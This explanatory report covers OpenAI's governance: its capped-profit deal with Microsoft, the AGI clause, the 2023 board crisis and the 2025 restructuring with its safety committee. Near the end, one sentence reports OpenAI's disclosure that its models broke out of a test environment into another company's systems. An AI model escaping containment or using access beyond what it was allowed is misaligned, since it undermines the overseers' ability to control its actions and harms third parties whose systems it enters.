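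*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports testimony from David Schizer, a tax and nonprofit law expert who testified for Musk's side. He said that under the 2023 terms, OpenAI had to make $275 billion before all the holders reached their caps. Only then would the nonprofit's claim on the remainder be worth anything. The nonprofit also had a capped stake for the intellectual property it had contributed, which OpenAI valued at $60.8 million. The return on that stake was capped at 100 times that value, or $6.08 billion. Of the first $275 billion, the nonprofit would therefore get about 2% and Microsoft about a third.

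The 2023 terms also let the cap grow. GeekWire reported from the trial that a footnote in a memo to Microsoft's board described a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. Four such increases would raise Microsoft's $92 billion cap to about $191 billion, and ten would raise it to about $570 billion. A stake that starts below such a cap and grows by less than 20% a year never reaches it.

The annual increase also undermined OpenAI's right to reinvest its cash, which was supposed to protect the mission from investors who wanted to be paid. From 2025 onwards, Microsoft's limit would have risen by a fifth with every year that passed without payouts, and the nonprofit would have had to wait longer for its residual.

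### What Microsoft put in

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, up to $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The companies kept the second investment quiet until they announced the third.

No published figure shows how much of Microsoft's investment arrived as cash and how much as credit for Azure, its cloud service. In 2019 some people guessed that the $1 billion was mostly Azure credit, but OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman replied that it was a cash investment (SiliconANGLE, 2019). Two people familiar with the terms of the 2023 deal told Fortune (2023) that much of its value would come as computing on Azure, and that this had also been true of the previous investment. The split may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI had agreed to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft, and much of any cash would have gone back there.

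The exclusive-supplier term dates from the first deal. In July 2019, OpenAI said that Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider" and its preferred partner for commercialising some of its technology (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI explained that building a product was the obvious way to pay for compute but would change its focus, so it would license technology instead.

Microsoft also obtained approval rights over the contract's "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These required the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so none could pass without its consent. According to GeekWire, Michael Wetter of Microsoft's corporate development team acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft's share had at one point reached 98%. He also said that Microsoft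 had never rejected a request, but a veto can still influence which requests people make.

Kahn also reported the profit split, citing documents and unnamed sources. Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it had earned another $92 billion. Microsoft's shares would then pass to the nonprofit. OpenAI would have to make about $17 billion of profit to repay the investment and another $188 billion to reach the cap, about $205 billion in total. The trial evidence suggests that the $92 billion may have included the $13 billion, in which case the total would be closer to $180 billion. At the time, OpenAI was projecting a loss of $544 million for 2022. Kahn thought that even on very optimistic assumptions Microsoft would have a claim on the profits for another decade.

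### The AGI clause

The cap limited Microsoft's returns, and a separate term, the AGI clause, limited its access to the technology. The 2019 statement referred to licensing "pre-AGI technologies", and Brockman said at the time that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular one. Under OpenAI's fuller 2023 description of the clause, quoted by VentureBeat, the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system.

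The original purpose was to let a supplier help pay for the research and sell the early results without gaining any right to the system that OpenAI thought might transform the world. The nonprofit could then decide how to use that system without first negotiating with a company that wanted to sell it.

The Charter's definition of AGI is too vague for a contract, however, since people can argue for years about what counts as "most economically valuable work." *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report in The Information that the 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

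If that report is right, the change took away most of the clause's value as a safeguard. The board's judgement that a system was too powerful to license was no longer enough, because the board also had to show that the system could earn investors everything they were due. A dangerous model with modest commercial prospects would have stayed within Microsoft's licence. Musk's lawyer went further at the trial and said that the 2023 terms gave Microsoft access to AGI itself, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public description from the same year.

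Even under the original wording, declaring AGI would have been daunting for the board, because OpenAI would have cut its supplier off from OpenAI's most valuable technology while still relying on that supplier's computers. The board never declared AGI, and the companies dropped the clause in April 2026.

### What the cap left alone

Under a profit cap, an investor whose returns have reached the limit gains nothing more from a reckless launch. Until then, the investor wants growth as much as any shareholder does, and OpenAI's investors remained below the limit for the whole period.

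The cap also applied only to Microsoft's return as an investor, not to what it could earn by renting out servers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, recognized this in a July 2019 email, before the first deal was public. She noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and did not think it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she wrote, the real money would come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

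The cap did not affect who supplied the compute. Evidence from these years suggests that dependence on Microsoft affected OpenAI's priorities, at least on the commercial side. In February 2021, while negotiating the second investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million of revenue. She testified that Altman had told her reaching this goal was important for securing Microsoft's continued investment, and OpenAI expanded its sales effort. Former employees told Kahn that the 2019 investment had pushed the company towards commercial products and language models at the expense of other research.

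None of this shows that Microsoft overruled a safety decision. Altman may have wanted the revenue anyway, and language models turned out to be a very good investment. But the $92 billion cap could not have blocked a $100 million revenue target, which was far below it.

### The case for the design

In its 2025 letter, OpenAI argued that Microsoft had never controlled it, on the grounds that Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, had not funded the nonprofit directly, and had invested in a company whose paperwork put the mission above profit. OpenAI's defence also relies on the nonprofit having kept both its capped stake and everything left over after the investors had their share. Musk himself testified that he had no problem with the 2019 and 2021 investments because the returns were capped, The Mendocino Voice reported.

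Some of OpenAI's critics valued the structure too. In a court filing supporting Musk, a group of former employees called it a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from the mission. The open letter Not For Private Gain defended the original nonprofit because it had a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors.

The board had real legal authority and used it to dismiss Altman in November 2023, although he was back within days. The residual was also a serious promise, since it would have given the public most of the value of an extreme success. If AGI were worth trillions of dollars, $275 billion would be a small price for the capital that built it. However, both protections dealt with who would make the final decisions and who would receive the eventual profits, and neither addressed OpenAI's need for chips every month.

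### Why OpenAI removed the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to change its structure. The following May, it told the attorney general that its units did not give investors or employees "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds for this reason, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change. Among rivals without a profit cap, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion.

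Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI's Future Profits* that Microsoft's large claim on OpenAI's future profits lowered the value of newer investors' shares, and that Microsoft could veto any change to that claim. The 2019 deal between the two companies had also restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital, according to Fortune (2025). A funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring by the end of 2025. The restructuring would remove the limit on Microsoft's profits from OpenAI, and it needed the approval of Microsoft, OpenAI's main compute supplier.

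Microsoft agreed, and on 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. Microsoft and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, each received a little over a quarter. Bret Taylor, the chairman, said that the more OpenAI succeeded, the more the nonprofit's stake would be worth. OpenAI also says the change lets every shareholder benefit proportionally from any rise in value.

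Whether the nonprofit gained financially depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The table compares the nonprofit's 26% stake with what it would have received under the 2023 terms if OpenAI had paid out its whole value at once. In this calculation, holders share the first $275 billion in proportion to their caps, and the annual increases and investors who arrived after 2023 are left out. The first two values for OpenAI are roughly what Morgan Stanley estimated for Microsoft and Goldman Sachs estimated for OpenAI during the negotiations. The third is the valuation when the deal closed.

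| OpenAI's value | Nonprofit's share under the 2023 terms | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | About $3 billion | $39 billion |
| $353 billion | About $84 billion | $92 billion |
| $500 billion | About $231 billion | $130 billion |

The nonprofit's old residual claim is worth more than its shares only if OpenAI is worth more than about $363 billion. At a $500 billion valuation, a single 20% increase in everyone's cap would cut the residual from $231 billion to about $177 billion, which is still more than the shares. But the investors who valued OpenAI at $500 billion were buying uncapped stock, and they would presumably have paid less, or not invested, if the nonprofit had kept its residual claim.

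## Two tests of independence: DeepMind and the OpenAI board crisis of 2023

OpenAI set up its nonprofit board and its profit cap before it took billions from a compute supplier. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, first sold itself to its supplier, Google, and then spent years asking for legal protection for its independence, which Google refused in 2021. OpenAI's board had the kind of authority that DeepMind's founders wanted. In November 2023 it used that authority to dismiss the chief executive, and it reinstated him four days later.

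### DeepMind's bid for autonomy

Google paid $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014, according to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*. Co-founder Demis Hassabis had spent much of the previous year negotiating the terms, under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity. Google also promised an ethics board to oversee the technology. The early investors left with a 5,000% return, and Google became DeepMind's main source of money.

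The founders later asked for more than a promise, reasoning that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which draws on a Wall Street Journal story. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

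Google covered DeepMind's large losses, which left the founders little to bargain with. To leave, they would have needed another backer, another source of chips, and Google's consent to part with research it owned. But as the owner, Google could have refused to change the structure just as easily if DeepMind had been profitable. Google's funding and compute probably do more to explain why the founders had no good answer to the refusal than why Google refused. The account of the talks comes largely from unnamed people who spoke to the Journal, so the outcome is clearer than Google's reasons.

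The terms of the 2014 sale came up again in 2026. Alex Turner, who has since resigned, described trying and failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen. If so, the condition did not stop Google.

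That August, an engineer told Fortune (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026) that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Other staff described a steady pull towards Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Even if Google is right, it can withdraw any autonomy it grants voluntarily.

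### What OpenAI's directors were not told

OpenAI's board had no such owner above it. Its directors could dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, without the agreement of anyone, including Microsoft, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Three of the six directors in November 2023 worked at OpenAI: Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who had worked with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

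The directors depended on Altman for information. McCauley and Toner learned from screenshots on social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, according to depositions that GeekWire reviewed. Altman called the launch a research preview of existing technology and said that the board had discussed a chat product for months. He conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

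The directors also had trouble finding out what the company's safety reviewers had approved. OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky releases. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later discovered that it had approved only one.

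On the same account, the directors did not hear from Altman about a trial of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India before the safety body had approved it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, gave similar evidence at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony that Microsoft deployed a version of the model through Bing before the joint body had evaluated it. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because the same process would have to work for much more capable systems.

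Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* provides earlier evidence of a test of this kind. It reported in February 2023 that Microsoft had publicly tried out its chatbot in India the previous November, and that users had already complained about its behaviour. *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed allegations in the later press account of the episode. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers had Campbell agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI.

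If Campbell is right, a compute supplier bypassed a safety check it had agreed to share. Microsoft did not have to pressure anyone at OpenAI, because it had a licence to the technology and a search engine to put it in. OpenAI's board did not know about the release, so it could not stop it.

### How the directors prepared

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition in the Musk case, he said he had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Several departures from the board had produced that majority. At the request of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He recommended dismissal and sent the memo as a disappearing email to only the three outside directors. Sutskever said that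 if Altman had learned of the discussions, he would have found a way to make them disappear.

The majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner published an article that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. If she had left and a friend of Altman's had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three, which may explain some of the hurry that followed.

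### 17 to 21 November 2023

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her to run the company. On Friday she phoned Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon California time. The board published a short statement saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as a director. He resigned from the company within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers.

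By 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella had texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he forwarded a plan from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed".

The directors were also looking for a way to resolve the crisis. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, and Toner seemed to him the most supportive of it. The talks were extremely brief because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though Sutskever could not say what they were. The need for Microsoft's consent might have been another obstacle, since its 2019 approval rights covered mergers.

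By Sunday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

The staff responded with a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed it, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Many had money at stake, because the dismissal coincided with a tender offer in which employees could sell some of their shares. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

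On Tuesday 21 November, Altman and Microsoft's executives texted about who should sit on OpenAI's next board. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* gives the names from an unredacted copy of the messages. Scott rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Nadella raised the investor Bing Gordon's Amazon connections. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation. Altman then proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Smith called Summers "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman asked whether Microsoft could live with that board, and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

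OpenAI announced the deal that night. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor and Summers joined the board. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed.

### Why Microsoft's offer was credible

Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, a figure Nadella later confirmed. This would be enough to match the pay and unvested shares that employees would leave behind. It averages about $33 million for each of 750 people, though senior staff held far more. Google was one of the few companies that could have paid that much.

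Google also had chips, though in late 2023 they were scarce everywhere. OpenAI's work already ran on Microsoft's machines. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and had diverted capacity from its own AI teams to OpenAI. If the staff had moved, Microsoft could have given much of that capacity to the new subsidiary.

OpenAI's staff could have carried on with much of the same work at Microsoft because it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. At any other rich employer, such as Google, they would have had to leave their models behind and start again. Nadella said that he had insisted on access to OpenAI's intellectual property because Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency" on the company. In an April 2022 email, he had worried that Microsoft would become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

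The licence and the computers made the move practical, and the money made it acceptable to people who would lose shares. Microsoft never had to carry out the plan. Nadella called it "definitely not my preferred thing", because the existing partnership suited Microsoft better. According to Courthouse News, he told the court that he feared a mass exit and wanted to reassure customers and stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI.

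### Who defeated the board

Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that people still disagree, three years later, about what drove the events. Luciano-Adams reports that Musk accused Microsoft of helping to engineer a "coup" and seize the board. The texts give this some support, because they show executives at Microsoft, a supplier with no seat on the nonprofit's board, screening its future directors. Nadella admitted that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, while Desmond-Hellmann did the following March.

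But the directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, and Microsoft's approval rights over OpenAI's structure did not help it reverse the decision. Researchers were resigning on Friday night, two days before Nadella's public offer. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave. Summers became a director despite Smith's objection. Nadella testified that Altman's side had started the conversation about candidates and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. GeekWire's account of the messages includes no threat to withhold chips or money.

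The jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI after two hours because he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Jurors therefore never decided whether Microsoft had aided a breach of OpenAI's charitable duties, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, and the judge dismissed that claim with the rest.

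The case that employees were the decisive force comes from people who had helped to remove Altman and then changed sides. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, but she backed Altman's return because she believed OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Sutskever voted to reinstate him because, he testified, he expected OpenAI to be destroyed otherwise, CTech reported. Neither described giving in to a demand from Microsoft.

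It is harder to tell how far the employees acted to protect their shares. A collapse would have ruined the tender offer and the value of their holdings. Some may also have worried about losing vested equity, since OpenAI's exit documents contained terms for taking it back. Altman said in May 2024 that the company had never used those terms and should never have had them (Fortune, 2024). But people also sign such letters out of loyalty, or because everyone around them has signed. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra). Sutskever, whose own stake was worth around $7 billion by the time of the trial, said that he had not been concerned about losing it.

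An explanation based on equity also leaves out Microsoft's offer to hire the employees. Resigning would normally have destroyed the value of their shares, so the threat to resign made financial sense only if the board gave way or someone else was willing to make up the loss.

The board's own mistakes explain why it had so few allies. In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. They had expected Altman's dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. But they had acted on a shortened timetable, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman answer their concerns.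 WilmerHale also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Sutskever was about as critical, calling the process rushed and the board inexperienced. His memo relied heavily on Murati's accounts, and he said it "didn't occur to me" to check them with the other people involved. One of her complaints was that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip review by the joint safety body (Futurism's *Under Oath*). Two years later, Sutskever still did not know whether the model had gone through that review.

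The directors explained themselves badly as well. When executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of the Charter, since OpenAI's stated duty is to humanity and not to its own survival. But it was very unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company, particularly without evidence of a danger that would justify the loss. Nadella said that he never got a specific reason for the dismissal beyond the public statement.

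Some of the secrecy was hard to avoid. Warning Microsoft a week ahead would have given it time to lobby, and the directors believed that Altman would use any notice to save himself. They could still have interviewed the witnesses named in the memo, secured Murati's public support, and written an explanation for the staff before Friday. It is impossible to know whether that would have been enough. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* notes that OpenAI released only a summary of the review. The committee that commissioned the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

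The employees' threat to leave seems to have forced the reversal. The board's poor case helped unite them, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Without Microsoft, many would probably still have left, for Google or a company founded by Altman, but more slowly and with less certainty about their pay and models. A better-prepared board might have used that time to win some of them over.

The crisis was also an imperfect test of a safety decision. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development, but TechCrunch lists the test in India among the warning signs that led to it. Both accounts can be true if the directors were troubled by Altman keeping such things from them rather than by the test itself. McCauley testified that the board could not trust the information it needed to oversee the company. Still, the directors never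 told the staff that a particular model was dangerous and had to be delayed. Employees who rebelled over an unexplained dismissal might have accepted a delay supported by test results, although their shares and Microsoft's offer would have given them the same reasons to rebel.

By the three-part test, the board could make a costly decision but could not prevent its reversal, and three of the four directors behind the decision lost their seats. McCauley and Toner later argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.

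### Microsoft's observer seat

Microsoft had learned of Altman's dismissal from a phone call minutes beforehand. After the crisis it pushed for a non-voting observer seat on the board, which would let it hear of such decisions earlier. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board and three new directors were added: Desmond-Hellmann, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. Campbell told the court she had worried that the post-crisis directors lacked comparable safety experience. When asked why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a safety background, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem.

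Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024, effective immediately. In its letter, it cited "significant progress" by the new board and confidence in OpenAI's direction, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Competition regulators were examining its ties to OpenAI at the time, according to ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat as antitrust scrutiny of artificial intelligence pacts*, so Microsoft had another reason to leave. It kept its licence and its right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure, and OpenAI would need that approval the following year.

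## OpenAI's control structure since 2025 and its looser tie to Microsoft

In December 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would run the company, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and reviewed the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI left the nonprofit in control after prompting from the two offices.

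The revised restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI.

### Who appoints and removes the directors

The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N stock, which OpenAI described in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). As long as the Foundation holds this stock, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors.

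Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain, the campaign whose open letter had defended the old nonprofit, cites this rule from the company's certificate of incorporation in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

Suppose every ordinary share carries one vote on removing a director, and shareholdings are the same as in October 2025. If the Foundation wants to keep a director, the other shareholders hold 74% of the votes and would need nine-tenths of those votes to reach the required two-thirds. They would need Microsoft's support, because the rest hold only 47%. Investors could remove at most three of the company's nine directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Investors would struggle to take control of the company this way, but the threat of removal might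 still worry a director who was about to support a costly delay.

Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the board. Bracy, who belongs to a coalition critical of the restructuring, presents this as a risk that investors should know about. Such a sale might be better for safety, because a decision that lowered OpenAI's value would then cost the Foundation much less. But the Foundation would also lose its 26% of the vote on dismissing directors. If the buyers sided with the other investors, they could reach two-thirds of that vote even without Microsoft.

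The Foundation loses control only if it gives up its Class N stock or agrees to weaken the stock's rights, and the California memorandum leaves that choice to the Foundation's board. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal, but the memorandum does not include a power to veto it. OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that the Foundation would keep its powers after the sale.

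The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price has risen, the more the Foundation receives. A tenfold rise from OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion would make the company worth at least $5 trillion. EconoTimes puts the value of the Foundation's rights to further shares, presumably this warrant, at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

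Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for choosing speed when the public needs caution. Six months matter little over 15 years, so the warrant probably gives the Foundation little reason to oppose a short delay. It would give the Foundation more reason to oppose giving up OpenAI's lead, which the Charter's promise to stop competing could require.

### The safety terms

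On most questions, OpenAI Group's directors must balance shareholders' returns against the mission, like the directors of any public benefit corporation. Both attorneys general required an exception for safety and security, where the directors may consider only the mission and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". When deciding whether to delay a dangerous model, they would have to ignore the lost revenue and any loss to Microsoft as a shareholder.

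The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require extra precautions or stop a release, even when the model falls within the company's own risk limits. OpenAI also promised a contract between the Foundation and the company that would give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee predates the restructuring, and the attorneys general made sure that it stayed with the nonprofit.

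The new terms also give the committee better access to information than the directors had before the 2023 crisis. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive and anything else they are told about safety, but he still depends on what executives choose to tell them.

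OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes "safety and security" from ordinary business, as Not For Private Gain noted. Stopping a dangerous release is clearly a safety matter. A contract to buy $250 billion of computing looks more like ordinary business, so the directors could consider profit when they signed it. Yet such a large purchase makes any later delay more expensive, and the committee that can stop a model's release may have had no say in the purchase.

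The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim objects that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it" (Fortune, 2026). The company must publish its Charter, which covers long-term safety, as a guide to carrying out the mission. But OpenAI left the Charter's promise to stop competing out of the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that the promise is therefore not legally binding.

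### Two boards, mostly the same people

The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is less useful when its own directors would be dismissing themselves. After the restructuring, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who was not on the company's board. They also required annual training for directors who serve on both boards about the separate duties they owe to each.

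OpenAI at first increased the overlap between its two boards. In July 2026 it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both men's companies are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

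Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% over the next three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour outsiders can verify.

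The California memorandum's wording suggests that an existing director would leave the company's board, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI recruited a new director instead. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI published a year after the restructuring, accepts that this met the requirement. The appointment still left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards.

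A single safety specialist like Christiano cannot outvote the rest of the board, but he knows which test results to ask for and can hear what the company's directors discuss. The company's shareholders cannot vote him out because he has no seat on its board.

### Assessments after a year

When the restructuring took effect, the critic Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter provided some such evidence in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the committee had met no pushback.

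The two delays are the best public evidence that the committee's power is more than a formality. Nobody has published their dates, length or cost, so they may have happened before the restructuring or been too short to concern an investor.

In September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record against each term set by the attorneys general and judged that OpenAI was keeping, or presumably keeping, most of them. The group worried most about capacity for oversight, because the committee consisted of part-time directors, the Foundation had no chief executive, and there was no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also asked what the committee had known before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

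Under the California memorandum, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation would therefore be partly responsible for any shortage of staff, and the overlap between the boards might help explain such a shortage.

OpenAI views the arrangement more favourably, and its announcement called it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, who work for the company, but this is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop a release. The company must also publish a report on its progress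 towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published one by September 2026, when the first was nearly due.

*OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also draws attention to the directors' personal investments. About two months after signing the California memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, the director Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own shares. All three may therefore benefit personally when OpenAI buys more chips from Cerebras.

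### Three versions of the Microsoft contract

Microsoft supported the restructuring as part of a new commercial agreement, which the two companies changed six months later. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts at least three revisions of the partnership's terms since the start of 2025. Much of the bargaining concerned OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.

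The table's earlier terms come from Microsoft's own announcement (Microsoft, 2025), and the two later versions come from OpenAI's (OpenAI, 2025; OpenAI, 2026). The description of the original AGI clause comes from TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | API available only on Azure | API only on Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but on Azure first |
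| First refusal on new compute | Microsoft had it from January 2025 | Ended | None |
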